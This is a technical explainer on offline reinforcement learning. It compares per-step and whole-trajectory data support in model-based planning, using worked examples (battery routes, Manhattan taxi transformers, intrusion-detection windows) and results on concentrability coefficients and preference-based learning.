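# Support for single steps and support for whole trajectories in multi-step plans

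## What does it mean for a step, or a whole plan, to be supported by data?

A model-based planner chooses actions by first simulating them in a learned model of the world. The model is trained on recorded experience, so its predictions are most trustworthy where there is a lot of data, and designers often restrict the search to states and actions that resemble the data. They usually check this one step at a time, so every step of a fifty-step plan can pass even if no one has ever recorded the whole sequence. Whether that matters depends on how resemblance is defined and how many steps are checked together.

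### The vocabulary

The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard account. At each step t the environment is in some state sₜ: for a delivery robot, perhaps its position, speed and load. The agent takes an action aₜ. The environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ and returns a reward, a number that measures how much the move helped. One such move, made up of a state, an action and the next state, is a transition. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and following a policy for a number of steps produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). The probability of a trajectory is a product:

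p(τ) = d₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

Here d₀ is the distribution of starting states and T is the environment's rule for how one state follows another. Each T in the product depends only on the current state and action. This assumption, the Markov property, holds when the state description makes all earlier history irrelevant to what happens next. Such a description is called a Markov state, and real sensors rarely provide one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) bases its formal account on an agent that receives only partial observations of a hidden state. Most work on learning from fixed logs treats the observations as if they were Markov states, as Prudencio and colleagues acknowledge.

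Before any learning starts, a behaviour policy (a human operator, an older controller, or a mixture of several) acts in the environment, and its logged trajectories form a fixed dataset. A learned dynamics model, or world model, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Feeding its predictions back in as inputs produces an imagined trajectory, called a rollout. A planner then simulates candidate action sequences and selects promising ones by search or optimisation, as described in the survey *World Models* (2026). The cross-entropy method is a widely used planner. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran a version that samples 300 action sequences, scores each one on the model, refits its sampling distribution to the best 30, and repeats the cycle 30 times, scoring 9,000 candidates to produce one plan.

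### Why search turns up the model's mistakes

The score that a model gives a plan is the plan's real value plus an error. Choosing the highest score among thousands of plans therefore favours both plans that are good and plans that the model overrates. The planner doesn't look for errors, but a wider or longer search gives a badly mispredicted sequence more chances to outrank an accurately predicted one. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, compare this to finding adversarial examples for a classifier, which are inputs optimised until the classifier gives a confident wrong answer. The comparison fits best when the planner treats its actions as free variables. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) identifies the same problem in planners that follow the model's gradient: nothing keeps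 their action sequences close to the behaviour in the training data, so the search drives the model into regions that training rarely or never covered.

Tian and colleagues measured the effect by executing the plan after every iteration of the search instead of only at the end. On Wall, a task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, plans succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Yet the model's prediction of the objective that the search minimizes kept falling over the standard 30 iterations. Wall is an extreme case because the stored positions in its training data record half the movement shown in the video frames, and the search exploited the resulting error with oversized actions. On other tasks, the decline in success was milder or absent. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans in seven failed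 on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier iteration had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines exploitation as a reversal in ranking, where policy π is better than policy π′ in reality but worse under the model. The paper considers the set of all policies whose rule may change from step to step. It proves that if two transition models rank these policies differently, and neither model gives every policy the same score, then at least one pair of policies must be ranked in strictly opposite orders. The theorem doesn't establish whether a planner will encounter such a pair or how much worse the resulting plan would be, which are the things that restricting the planner to supported plans might influence.

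### Three meanings of "supported"

Under the loosest definition, an action is supported if the behaviour policy gives it a probability above zero. *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) requires a learned policy to take only such actions. This rule is mathematically clean but weak. If the controller that produced the logs added Gaussian noise to every command, then every possible command had positive density, and the rule excludes nothing. Nor can anyone determine the full set of positive-probability actions from a finite log.

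Most practical definitions therefore require density above a threshold. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count an action as supported at state s when π_β(a|s) > ε, where π_β is the behaviour policy and ε is a small number the designer picks. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same test to the empirical frequency of each action in the log, and define the support as empty at any state the log does not contain. Taken literally, this definition leaves the support empty almost everywhere when states are continuous sensor readings, because exactly the same state hardly ever recurs. Filling the gaps requires a density model, and Mao and colleagues warn that fitting one accurately is hard when actions have many dimensions and the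 logs mix several styles of behaviour.

A threshold on density differs from a "density constraint", which keeps the learned policy's probabilities close to the behaviour policy's. Suppose the logged operator braked early 1% of the time. A support rule with a threshold below 1% lets the new policy brake early every time, while a density constraint penalizes it for doing so.

The third meaning, closeness to a finite sample, dispenses with the behaviour policy and works from the logged points themselves: an action counts as supported if it lies within distance ε of an action in the log. Mao and colleagues prove that this can stand in for true support at a given state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the balls of radius ε around n independent logged actions match the real support to within ε, provided that

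n ≥ [log N + log(1/δ)] / [C₀ (ε/2)ᵈ]

where d is the number of action dimensions, N the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the support, and C₀ a constant that rules out vanishingly thin patches in the distribution. The exponent is the expensive part. Halving ε multiplies the bound by at least 2ᵈ, which for a six-dimensional action means 64 times as much data, and all of it at one state.

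None of the three shows whether a step or plan is good. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy confined to supported actions in a small two-dimensional navigation task, and it still drove its agents into a wall because the learned value function had a false peak among those actions. Ni and colleagues argue that an action outside the support may turn out to be good, since the log holds too little evidence to tell either way.

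### How much of the plan to compare at once

Whichever meaning of support a designer adopts, they still have to choose whether to apply it to single steps or to whole plans. Suppose a vehicle's logs hold two journeys, one from A through M to C and the other from B through M to D. The planner proposes going from A through M to D. The logs contain every place and every leg on that route, but no logged journey follows the whole route.

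| What the test compares with the logs | In this plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each state | A, M, D | all logged |
| Each state-action pair | at A, head for M; at M, head for D | both logged |
| Each transition | left A, reached M; left M, reached D | both logged |
| Each window of two transitions | A to M to D | not logged |
| The whole trajectory | A to M to D | not logged |

A test on states alone misses unfamiliar actions. It will accept a robot arm's state if the pose is ordinary, even when the next command is ten times larger than any in the log. A subtler problem arises in planning, where the later states are the model's own forecasts and a false forecast can look ordinary. Tian and colleagues scored plans by the distance from the last predicted state to its nearest neighbour in the training data, then measured how well this score separated failed plans from successful ones. On a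 scale where 0.5 is chance, it reached 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, a task of moving a cube with a robot arm. In 95% of the failed Cube plans, the last predicted state was as close to the training data as a real frame is.

Adding the action closes the first gap, provided the test judges the action together with its state. Limiting actions alone is weaker. The same researchers clipped every sampled action to the range in the training data. Among problems that had been solved earlier, the share on which the final plan failed fell from 52% to 37% on Wall but stayed at 16% on Cube, where only 3% of actions had been out of range before clipping. The failing Cube plans combined in-range actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

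A test on state-action pairs does not cover the model's prediction of the next state. The model can predict an impossible next state from a well-supported pair, and only a test on the full transition, including the next state, compares the predicted outcome with recorded ones. A transition test still misses any pattern that spans several steps.

Statisticians who look for faults in time series call such patterns collective anomalies. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives the example of a bank customer who withdraws $500 every day for a week, when a single such withdrawal would be normal for her. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) describes a sensor that stops updating and repeats one valid reading. Some methods that detect unusual single points fail completely on collective anomalies.

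Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend this point to learned models, where locally plausible transitions may add up to an unrealistic trajectory. They score the latest k transitions of a rollout together as a window, (sₜ₋ₖ₊₁, aₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). An encoder trained on logged windows maps this window to a vector, and the support score is the vector's average distance to the K nearest vectors from logged windows. To set the cut-off, they score every logged window against all the others and take a chosen quantile of those scores. A rollout stops at the first transition whose window scores above the cut-off.

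A test that checks windows of k steps misses anything that takes more than k steps to show. If the bank customer has once withdrawn $500 on two consecutive days, a test with a two-day window will accept her whole week of $500 withdrawals, because each overlapping pair of days matches something she has done before.

### Why newness alone tells so little

Comparing entire trajectories accounts for every pattern across steps, but requiring an exact match makes the comparison nearly useless. With 4 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ action sequences, or about 1.1 × 10¹². A log of a million trajectories contains fewer than one in a million of them, even if no two are alike. If the behaviour policy chose evenly among the four actions, its own next trajectory would almost certainly be new too. A policy that does nearly the same thing every time produces more exact repeats, so a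 new sequence is more informative, but with continuous actions exact repeats almost never occur. A usable definition of whole-trajectory support must therefore be based on density or closeness, so that a new sequence can be supported if it lies among the logged ones without matching any of them exactly.

Almost every long plan is new, so the useful question is which kinds of newness make the model's prediction wrong. Some do so without visibly changing the imagined trajectory. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) reports an experiment with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model, trained here to make a simulated figure walk. As the researchers lowered the ground friction from 0.5 to 0.10, the reward in the real simulator fell from about 650 to about 200. The world model's rollouts began from five observations made under the changed friction, yet the researchers' measure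 of how far the imagined motion departs from constant velocity did not detectably change. The same contrast appeared with a policy trained across frictions from 0.1 to 1.7, so a policy unprepared for low friction does not explain it. A support test run on those imagined states would probably have passed them, since on this measure they looked like walking on ordinary ground.

The journey from A to D is new because it combines logged legs in a new order. If a vehicle at M is in the same condition whichever road it took there, the logged leg from M to D predicts that part of the new trip as well as it did the old one. The planner has then made a useful recombination, which researchers call stitching. But if the road from A changes the vehicle in a way the state description omits, such as by draining its battery, "at M" can mean two different situations, and the logs cover the leg to D in only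 one of them.

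## When does support at every step carry over to the whole plan?

A trajectory's probability is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the probability of the action, π_β(aₜ|sₜ), and the probability of the next state, T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ).

If support means any positive probability, its loosest meaning, then checking each step and checking the whole trajectory give the same answer. The probability that the behaviour policy produces a finite plan is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, of each planned action in the state where the plan takes it, and of each transition to the next planned state. This product is positive exactly when every factor is positive. So if every step is supported and the starting state can occur, the behaviour policy could have produced the whole plan, even if it never did.

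A plan can have positive probability overall and still be very unlikely. If the behaviour policy picks each planned action half the time and every outcome is certain, a fifty-step plan has probability 0.5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. This low probability is harmless when the plan is executed, because the planner's controller carries out the actions itself, so the π factors drop out and only the T factors matter. But if each imagined outcome follows its action 90% of the time, all fifty occur with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the plan will almost never unfold as imagined even though each transition is common.

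The formula also assumes that whoever produced the logs chose each action from the current state alone. Suppose the logged journeys from A to C and from B to D both pass through M and belong to two drivers who never vary their routes. The route from A through M to D then has probability zero under the behaviour policy, but its outcome can still be predicted if the forecast for each leg is sound.

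The argument that support at every step carries over to the whole plan fails when a test accepts steps that are only near the data, because small discrepancies can build up along the plan. It also does not cover goals defined over the whole trajectory. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) note in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy for such goals generally depends on the entire history. The argument also fails if the test doesn't check the transitions or if the recorded state is incomplete.

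### Transitions that no one checked

Suppose a warehouse robot has logged attempts to drive east on both sides of a closed shutter. On the west side it hit the shutter and stayed put, while on the east side it moved forward. A model that smooths over this difference may predict that driving east from the west side takes the robot through the shutter. The resulting plan is to drive east to the other side and then keep driving east. Both state-action pairs in the plan are in the log, but the plan is impossible because the transition probability between them, the T factor, is zero.

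The test has to cover the full transition, including the next state, because a model can predict a transition that has probability zero in the environment. Testing state-action pairs would be enough if the states came from the environment itself, which never produces such transitions. When outcomes are deterministic and exact states recur, one logged example of an action in a state is enough to tell whether a predicted transition is possible. When outcomes are random, one that is missing from the log may just be rare. To have a 95% chance of recording an outcome that occurs 1% of the time, the log needs about 300 attempts at the same action in the same state.

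### The battery example

Checking every transition still isn't enough if the state description leaves something out. Suppose the vehicle has a 10-unit battery and always sets out fully charged.

| Journey | Used on the way to M | Left at M | Needed for the next leg | Left on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to M to C (logged) | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B to M to D (logged) | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| A to M to D (planned) | 6 | 4 | 7 | −3 |

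Both logged journeys use 9 units. The planned one needs 13.

If the log records charge, a vehicle at M is in one of two states, with either 4 or 8 units left. The log contains the 4-unit state, from the journey to C, but it contains the action of heading for D only with 8 units left. A per-step test on state-action pairs therefore rejects the plan, because the log has no case of a vehicle heading for D from M with 4 units. A looser version of the test, which measures distance to the nearest logged pair, would accept the plan if its tolerance were wide enough to treat 4 and 8 units as neighbours.

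If the log records only places, heading from M to D is something that has worked every time anyone tried it. The model's estimate is an average over the roads by which vehicles reached M:

T̂(D | M, head for D) = Σₕ P(h | M, head for D) × T(D | h, M, head for D)

Here h is the road taken to M. Every logged vehicle that headed for D had come from B, so the estimate is 1, but the true value for a vehicle from A is 0. A trajectory's probability can always be written as a product over steps, but in general each factor depends on everything that happened before. A designer can replace that history with the current state only if the Markov property holds.

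More journeys of the same kind won't correct the estimate. Drivers can see the charge gauge even if the log omits it, so those who arrive from A may never try for D. In that case, another million trips would leave the estimate at 100%. If a fifth of the attempts did come from A, the estimate would settle at 80%, which is wrong for every trip because the true chance of arriving is 100% for vehicles from B and zero for vehicles from A.

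A test that checks each leg together with the one before it would flag the plan, since no logged journey runs from A to M to D. But it would also flag the plan if the road from A used only 2 units of charge and the trip were safe. The log records only places, so it is identical in both situations, and no check computed from it can distinguish them. Including the earlier leg makes the test more cautious, but distinguishing a useful recombination from one that strands the vehicle requires a charge sensor or knowledge of batteries.

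### How far back a test has to look

The battery example needs a memory of two legs because the vehicle was last full two legs ago. More generally, suppose the next state depends only on the last k state-action pairs and the behaviour policy uses no earlier history. Redefining the state as this stretch of history makes it Markov, so the product argument applies again. If every run of k consecutive transitions in the plan has positive probability under the behaviour policy, and the opening run can occur at the start of a trajectory, then the whole plan has positive probability. The runs must overlap, each starting one step after the previous one, because dividing the plan into separate blocks of k would leave the runs that span two blocks unchecked.

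Kim and Sreenath score windows of this form. They begin each rollout at a logged state with at least k − 1 real transitions before it, because the first steps would otherwise have too little history to fill a window. As the rollout proceeds, imagined transitions replace the real ones in the window.

A long window can be an inefficient way to store a small amount of information. A vehicle that makes twelve trips between charges needs a twelve-leg window, although a single number, the remaining charge, would be enough. No fixed k is long enough for wear that builds up over a vehicle's whole life. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, define a belief state as a function of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does. For the vehicle in the charging example, location and remaining charge together form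 a belief state. If a designer knows which variable is missing and can compute it from the log, adding it to the state is better than continuing to lengthen the window.

### Why six?

Computer security researchers also had to choose a window length. Stide, an intrusion detector developed at the University of New Mexico, monitors system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. It stores every window of a chosen length from normal runs and flags any new window that isn't in the store. It needed windows of at least six calls to detect every intrusion in its developers' test data, and the reason for that minimum wasn't clear.

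Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, traced stide's window length of six to what they call a minimal foreign sequence, which is absent from the normal data although every shorter piece of it is present. They planted such sequences, from 2 to 9 symbols long, in artificial data and ran stide with window lengths from 2 to 15. It detected a sequence exactly when the window was at least as long as the sequence, because a shorter window contains only familiar pieces. They then looked for minimal foreign sequences in the original data. One intrusion record had only one, which was six calls long (fork, connect, close, close, connect, open). In each of the ten other records they list, the shortest had length two. A window of six was therefore needed only for that one record, and without it a window of two would have been enough.

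The route A, M, D is also a minimal foreign sequence, because the log contains A to M and M to D but never the full route. This is harmless if place alone is a Markov state. If charge also matters but is missing, the full route's absence is the only sign of the problem in the log.

Nobody can find the right window length from normal data alone, because they contain no foreign sequences. Tan and Maxion make this point about intrusions, and it applies equally to plans, since a log of successful journeys doesn't show the length of the shortest combination that fails. They also concede that the six-call sequence might reflect a shortage of training data rather than the attack itself. The battery example has the same ambiguity, since a missing combination may be dangerous or merely untried.

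Tan and Maxion's second detector, which estimates the probability of each symbol from the ones before it, caught the planted sequences even with windows too short to contain them. They had built these sequences from pieces that each made up no more than 0.5% of the training data, so the pieces themselves were unusual. A density threshold could give the same early warning about a plan made of rare pieces, but it gives none in the battery example because both legs are routine.

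### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The problems so far come from what the environment depends on. A model that takes the whole history as input can also depend on earlier steps, even when the environment does not.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a list of the origin, the destination and then the turns, such as "east" or "north-west", followed by an end marker. The true state is the current intersection and the destination. The street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, fully determines what each turn does. After the origin, the list never gives the taxi's position, so the network has to infer it from the turns.

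*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* proves a result that closely parallels the product argument. If the set of next turns a model allows is exactly right after every history, then so is the set of complete routes it allows. Being almost right guarantees much less. For example, in a game where two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions if the columns are 1,000 disks high.

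A better test compares what the model predicts after different histories. In a world of this kind, two histories have led to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. Vafa and colleagues take this idea from the Myhill-Nerode theorem in formal language theory. They picked pairs of different routes of equal length that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. They sampled 30 continuations from the network's predictions after one route, using only turns with a predicted probability above 1%. Then they checked whether every turn in those continuations also had a probability above 1% after the other route. The pair failed if even one turn did not. They call the resulting score sequence compression.

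They trained networks on shortest paths, on shortest paths recomputed after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and on random walks. For the detour columns below, they replaced a share of the network's turns with random legal ones and counted the routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression (perfect = 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid, 10% detours | Valid, 75% detours |
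|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The scores for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. The three networks score almost the same on single turns but very differently on whole routes. The compression test shows a similar difference within one network, the one trained on random walks, which scored 100% when the continuations were one turn long and 50% when they ran to full length.

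Every detour consists of real streets and legal turns, so a per-step check would accept it. Yet replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-path network's valid routes from 99% to 69%. That network had trained only on efficient routes, so it had never had to interpret a ride with a detour. Training on random walks gives a network practice at tracking its position after odd sequences of turns. The random-walk network, which handled detours better, was also larger than the shortest-path one and had about thirty times as many rides to learn from. The noisy-path network is evidence against size or quantity of data as the explanation, because it was as large as the random-walk network and had a third as many rides, but handled detours no better than the shortest-path one. The result was similar in the board game Othello. When random legal moves replaced 10% of a network's own, 5% of games stayed valid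 for a network trained on championship games, against 97% for one trained on synthetic games.

Having the full history as input therefore doesn't ensure that a network extracts the state from it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues more broadly that transformers can be unreliable at tracking state even when the task is deterministic and needs only finite memory. By contrast, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) cites work on Othello networks whose internal representation of the board supports predictions even for positions that no legal game can reach.

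Later work on the taxi data suggests that Vafa and colleagues stopped training too early. Teoh and colleagues trained on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. A standard network then scored 0.65 on compression and kept 85% of its routes valid with 75% random detours. They trained another network to predict both the next turn and its own next internal state from the current one, which encourages it to summarize the history in a belief state. This network scored 0.71 on compression and kept 95% of its routes valid. Compression is only a rough guide to performance on detours, though, since a network trained with a different objective scored 0.32 and still kept 87% of its routes valid.

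Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the original random-walk network and dispute the idea that its map is incoherent. They could read the taxi's current position from this activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activity to move the taxi to a different intersection, the next turn suited the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network had correctly located the shared intersection after both routes, yet 94 of those pairs failed the compression test. Moving the destination further away, with the opening routes unchanged, lowered the test score from 0.983 to 0.167. The network therefore went wrong after the shared intersection, on the long rides that the continuations produced.

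Many of the errors occurred at least 60 turns into a ride with at least 20 still to go. Such states make up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides, but 5.4% in a stress test with more distant destinations. There the internal signal for the taxi's position weakens, and signals for other intersections interfere with it. Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal throughout each ride. On adversarial detours, which force the taxi to take the legal turn the network ranks lowest, this raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of position therefore explains some of the failures, but more than a quarter of these rides still failed.

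A planner acts on a model's forecasts, so an accurate internal map is little help if the forecasts still go wrong after an unusual history. A per-step check on intersections and turns would accept those long rides, since every intersection is familiar and every turn is legal. To flag them, the check would also have to cover the number of turns taken and the distance remaining. This network's accuracy depends on both, even though neither changes where a turn leads on the street map. A model that takes only the current state and action as input avoids the problem, because its forecast is the same whatever came before. But if its state description omits the battery charge, it can't work out the charge from the history.

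## How much more data does whole-plan support demand?

A plan can have positive probability at every step and still be so rare as a whole that no realistic log contains anything close to it. Whether this rarity is a problem depends on what a designer wants to learn from the log. The amount of data needed grows modestly with the length of the plan for some questions but doubles with every added step for others.

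### Two ratios

Coverage is a comparison of two policies: the behaviour policy π_β, which produced the log, and a target policy π, which someone wants to evaluate or run. For a planner, the target policy is the one that carries out the plan. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, define two ratios between them, both known as concentrability coefficients. The per-step coefficient uses occupancy, the probability dₕ(s, a) that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h:

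C_step = the largest value, over all h, s and a, of dₕ(s, a) under π ÷ dₕ(s, a) under π_β

The per-trajectory coefficient compares complete trajectories:

C_traj = the largest value, over all τ, of p(τ) under π ÷ p(τ) under π_β

A coefficient of 10 means the behaviour policy does everything the target does at least a tenth as often. If the target does something the behaviour policy never does, the coefficient is infinite. In C_traj, the environment's transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, leaving the product of the ratios π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) along the trajectory.

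Suppose the behaviour policy goes left or right with equal probability at each of H steps, the target always goes left, and the choice has no effect on the state. At each step the target goes left twice as often as the behaviour policy, so C_step is 2. The target always produces the all-left trajectory, while the behaviour policy produces it with probability 1/2ᴴ, so C_traj is 2ᴴ. For H = 20, C_traj is 1,048,576. In a log of a million such trajectories, about 500,000 go left at any given step, but there is a 39% chance that none goes left at every step.

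The explosion comes from how often the two policies disagree. If the behaviour policy nearly always goes left too, the trajectory ratio stays small even for long plans:

| Chance that the behaviour policy goes left | C_step | C_traj, 20 steps | C_traj, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 90% | 1.11 | 8.2 | 194 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The per-step coefficient can never exceed the per-trajectory one. The occupancy of a state-action pair is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through it, and a ratio of two sums is at most the largest ratio between matching terms. But the per-trajectory coefficient can exceed the per-step one by any amount. For any C above 1, Zhan and colleagues construct a case in which C_step is at most C but the target's trajectory never occurs in the logs, so C_traj is infinite.

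Window support falls between the two. In the left-right example, the behaviour policy goes left k times in a row from a given step with probability 1/2ᵏ, so for a six-step window the ratio is 64, however long the plan is. Each extra step in the window doubles the ratio, so a designer who lengthens the window to catch longer patterns needs about twice as many trajectories per added step to keep the same number of examples.

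### Sums are cheaper than sequences

Many questions about a plan can be answered without a logged trajectory that matches it. For example, off-policy evaluation estimates a target policy's average total reward from another policy's log. If going left earns 0.05 at each of the 20 steps and going right earns nothing, a target policy that always goes left has a true total reward of 1.

One way to estimate the value of always going left is to keep only the logged trajectories that go left at every step and multiply their total rewards by 2²⁰ to make up for their rarity. This estimate is correct on average, but almost every trajectory contributes zero and a rare one contributes over a million, so it takes about 105 million trajectories to bring the standard error down to 0.1. The other way is to reweight each step separately, doubling the reward whenever the logged action is left, and then add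 up the rewards. This estimate is also correct on average, and it needs only five trajectories to reach the same standard error.

The per-step method works because the log records a reward for each step. Often the log records only a total, such as whether the delivery arrived or the final score. A designer can still fit a per-step reward model by choosing rewards whose sums best match the logged totals. But errors can cancel within a logged trajectory when one step is scored too high and another too low, and the target policy might visit only the steps scored too high. The obvious protection is to require that the log cover the target's whole trajectories, which brings back the factor of 2ᴴ.

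Jia and colleagues prove that this demand is unnecessary when the logs come from a Markov policy, one that chooses each action from the current state alone. Let f(s, a) be any function of a single step, such as the error of a reward model, and let f(τ) be its sum over a trajectory. Their change-of-trajectory-measure lemma bounds the average of f(τ)² under the target by its average under the behaviour policy:

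average of f(τ)² under π ≤ constant × H³ × C_step × average of f(τ)² under π_β

The left-right example shows why a sum of per-step errors avoids exponential growth. Let δₕ be half the difference between the error for going left and the error for going right at step h. The behaviour policy's choices are independent, so the variance of its total error is the sum of the squares, δ₁² + … + δ_H². Switching to the target policy shifts the average total error by δ₁ + … + δ_H. The square of a sum of H numbers is at most H times the sum of their squares, so the squared shift is at most H times the variance of the logged totals. With δ = 0.01 at each of 20 steps, the logged totals have a standard deviation of about 0.045, and the target's average shifts by 0.2. That shift is sizeable, but the square of its ratio to the standard deviation is 20, rather than 2²⁰, or about a million.

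Real choices affect later states, so the general proof has to work through the states. Given a state that the behaviour policy visits often, what happens after it is independent of what happened before, because both the environment and the behaviour policy are Markov. If the error accumulated before the state varied a lot, the later error couldn't reliably cancel it, and the logged totals would vary a lot too. So when the logged totals are all close to zero, the error accumulated on the way to most states must be close to a number fixed for that state, and the error still to come must be close to minus that number. Jia and colleagues then show that the target policy meets states where this fails at most C_step times as often as the behaviour policy does. On a trajectory that avoids such states, the error at each step is roughly the difference between two of these fixed numbers, and the differences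 cancel when the steps are added together.

One factor of H in the H³ arises because the target can reach a bad state at any of H steps. The remaining H² arises because the small leftovers at each step can add up over those H steps, and their sum is squared.

This lemma describes growth rates, and its bound is loose for short plans because the constant in the proof is 7,425. With a per-step coefficient of 2, the bound is smaller than the trajectory ratio of 2ᴴ only from H = 29 onwards. At 50 steps, the bound is 1.9 × 10⁹ and the ratio is 1.1 × 10¹⁵. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves a tighter bound for the average error, rather than the average squared error. It shows that the squared shift is at most H × C_step times the variance in the log, which is 40 times the variance for 20 steps and a coefficient of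 2.

Ren and Xie also work out how much more data is needed when the log gives only each trajectory's total reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, their algorithm comes within ε of the best policy's average total after roughly H⁴ × C_step/ε² trajectories. They prove that some problems require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, against a known lower bound of H³/ε² when the log gives every step's reward. Their hard case has a single state per step, two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so the extra factor of H comes from seeing only a noisy total of the H rewards, not from poor coverage or an unfamiliar environment.

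A planner usually scores a plan by summing predicted rewards, so these results suggest that a model that predicts logged totals well will also score a new combination of covered steps reasonably well. But in both papers, the real environment generates the target's trajectories. If the learned model also mispredicts the next state, the planner sums rewards for states the plan will never reach, and the lemma does not bound that error.

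### When comparing trajectories reveals nothing

Some logs contain no scores, only people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. Zhan and colleagues prove that per-step coverage is not enough for such logs, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. For any per-step coefficient above 1, they describe logs from which no learner can find a near-optimal policy, however many comparisons it has. Ren and Xie prove that per-step coverage is enough under different assumptions about where the logs come from.

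In the main example from Zhan and colleagues there is only one state, and only the last two actions matter. Reward rule A gives one point for each left and rule B one point for each right. The log contains just two kinds of trajectory, and for a per-step coefficient of 2 they are equally common:

| Last two actions | Total under A | Total under B | Share of the log | Share if the two choices were independent |
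|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 2 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| left, right | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| right, left | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| right, right | 0 | 2 | 0% | 25% |

Every logged trajectory scores 1 under either rule, so people comparing them have no reason to prefer one to another, and their answers look the same whichever rule is true. Yet the best plan is left-left under rule A and right-right under rule B. Any plan's scores under the two rules add up to 2, so whichever plan a learner picks will fall at least one point short of the best possible score under one of the rules.

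To produce this log, a policy has to go right after going left and left after going right. The state doesn't include the previous action, so no Markov policy can do this. Zhan and colleagues allow the logged trajectories to have any distribution, including this one. Ren and Xie assume a Markov behaviour policy. With the same frequencies at each step, such a policy would choose the last two actions independently, producing left-left a quarter of the time and right-right another quarter. People would prefer one of them, and that preference would identify the rule.

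The proof of the change-of-measure lemma also fails on this log for the same reason. The two rules differ by a per-step function that sums to zero on every logged trajectory but to 2 on the left-left plan. The errors cancel on the logged trajectories because the logged choices depend on each other in a way the state doesn't capture.

Two ordinary operators can produce a log like this. One always goes left and then right, and the other always goes right and then left. Each follows a Markov policy that depends on the step number. Designers often pool such trajectories, and the combined log no longer comes from a single Markov policy. A designer can check for this problem by testing whether earlier actions help predict the next logged action once the current state is known. If they do, a guarantee that assumes Markov logs doesn't apply.

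A log with step-by-step rewards would avoid the problem, because a single trajectory from either operator would show whether left or right earns the point. The missing left-left combination does harm only when all the feedback is about whole trajectories.

Even with Markov logs, comparisons can be expensive. Ren and Xie use the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which a person prefers the better of two trajectories with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γΔ)), where Δ is the difference in total reward and γ is how sharply the person discriminates. Their data requirement includes a factor of 1 + 1/α, with

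α = (γ²/2) × e^(γH)/(1 + e^(γH))²

If γ is 1 and H is 20, then 1/α is about 970 million. It is this large because a person who almost always prefers the better trajectory gives the same answer whether the gap is 10 points or 20, so the answers contain almost no information about the gap's size. If γ is 0.05, the person's answers are much noisier, but 1/α falls to about 4,100. The requirement is an upper bound, so a learner might need less data. But Jia and colleagues, whose bound for comparisons grows exponentially with the range of total rewards, regard that growth as a basic feature of this preference model and not a weakness of the proof. Per-step coverage removes the 2ᴴ factor that comes from rare trajectories, but an exponential factor from the preference model can remain.

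If the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory, the data must cover whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the shortfall that grows with C_traj, and their algorithm nearly matches it when the log is large. If the environment is unknown, the algorithm also has to learn how one state follows another, but per-step coverage is enough for that, even when the reward is defined over whole trajectories. So data that are enough to learn what a plan will do may be far too few to learn how people would judge the whole plan.

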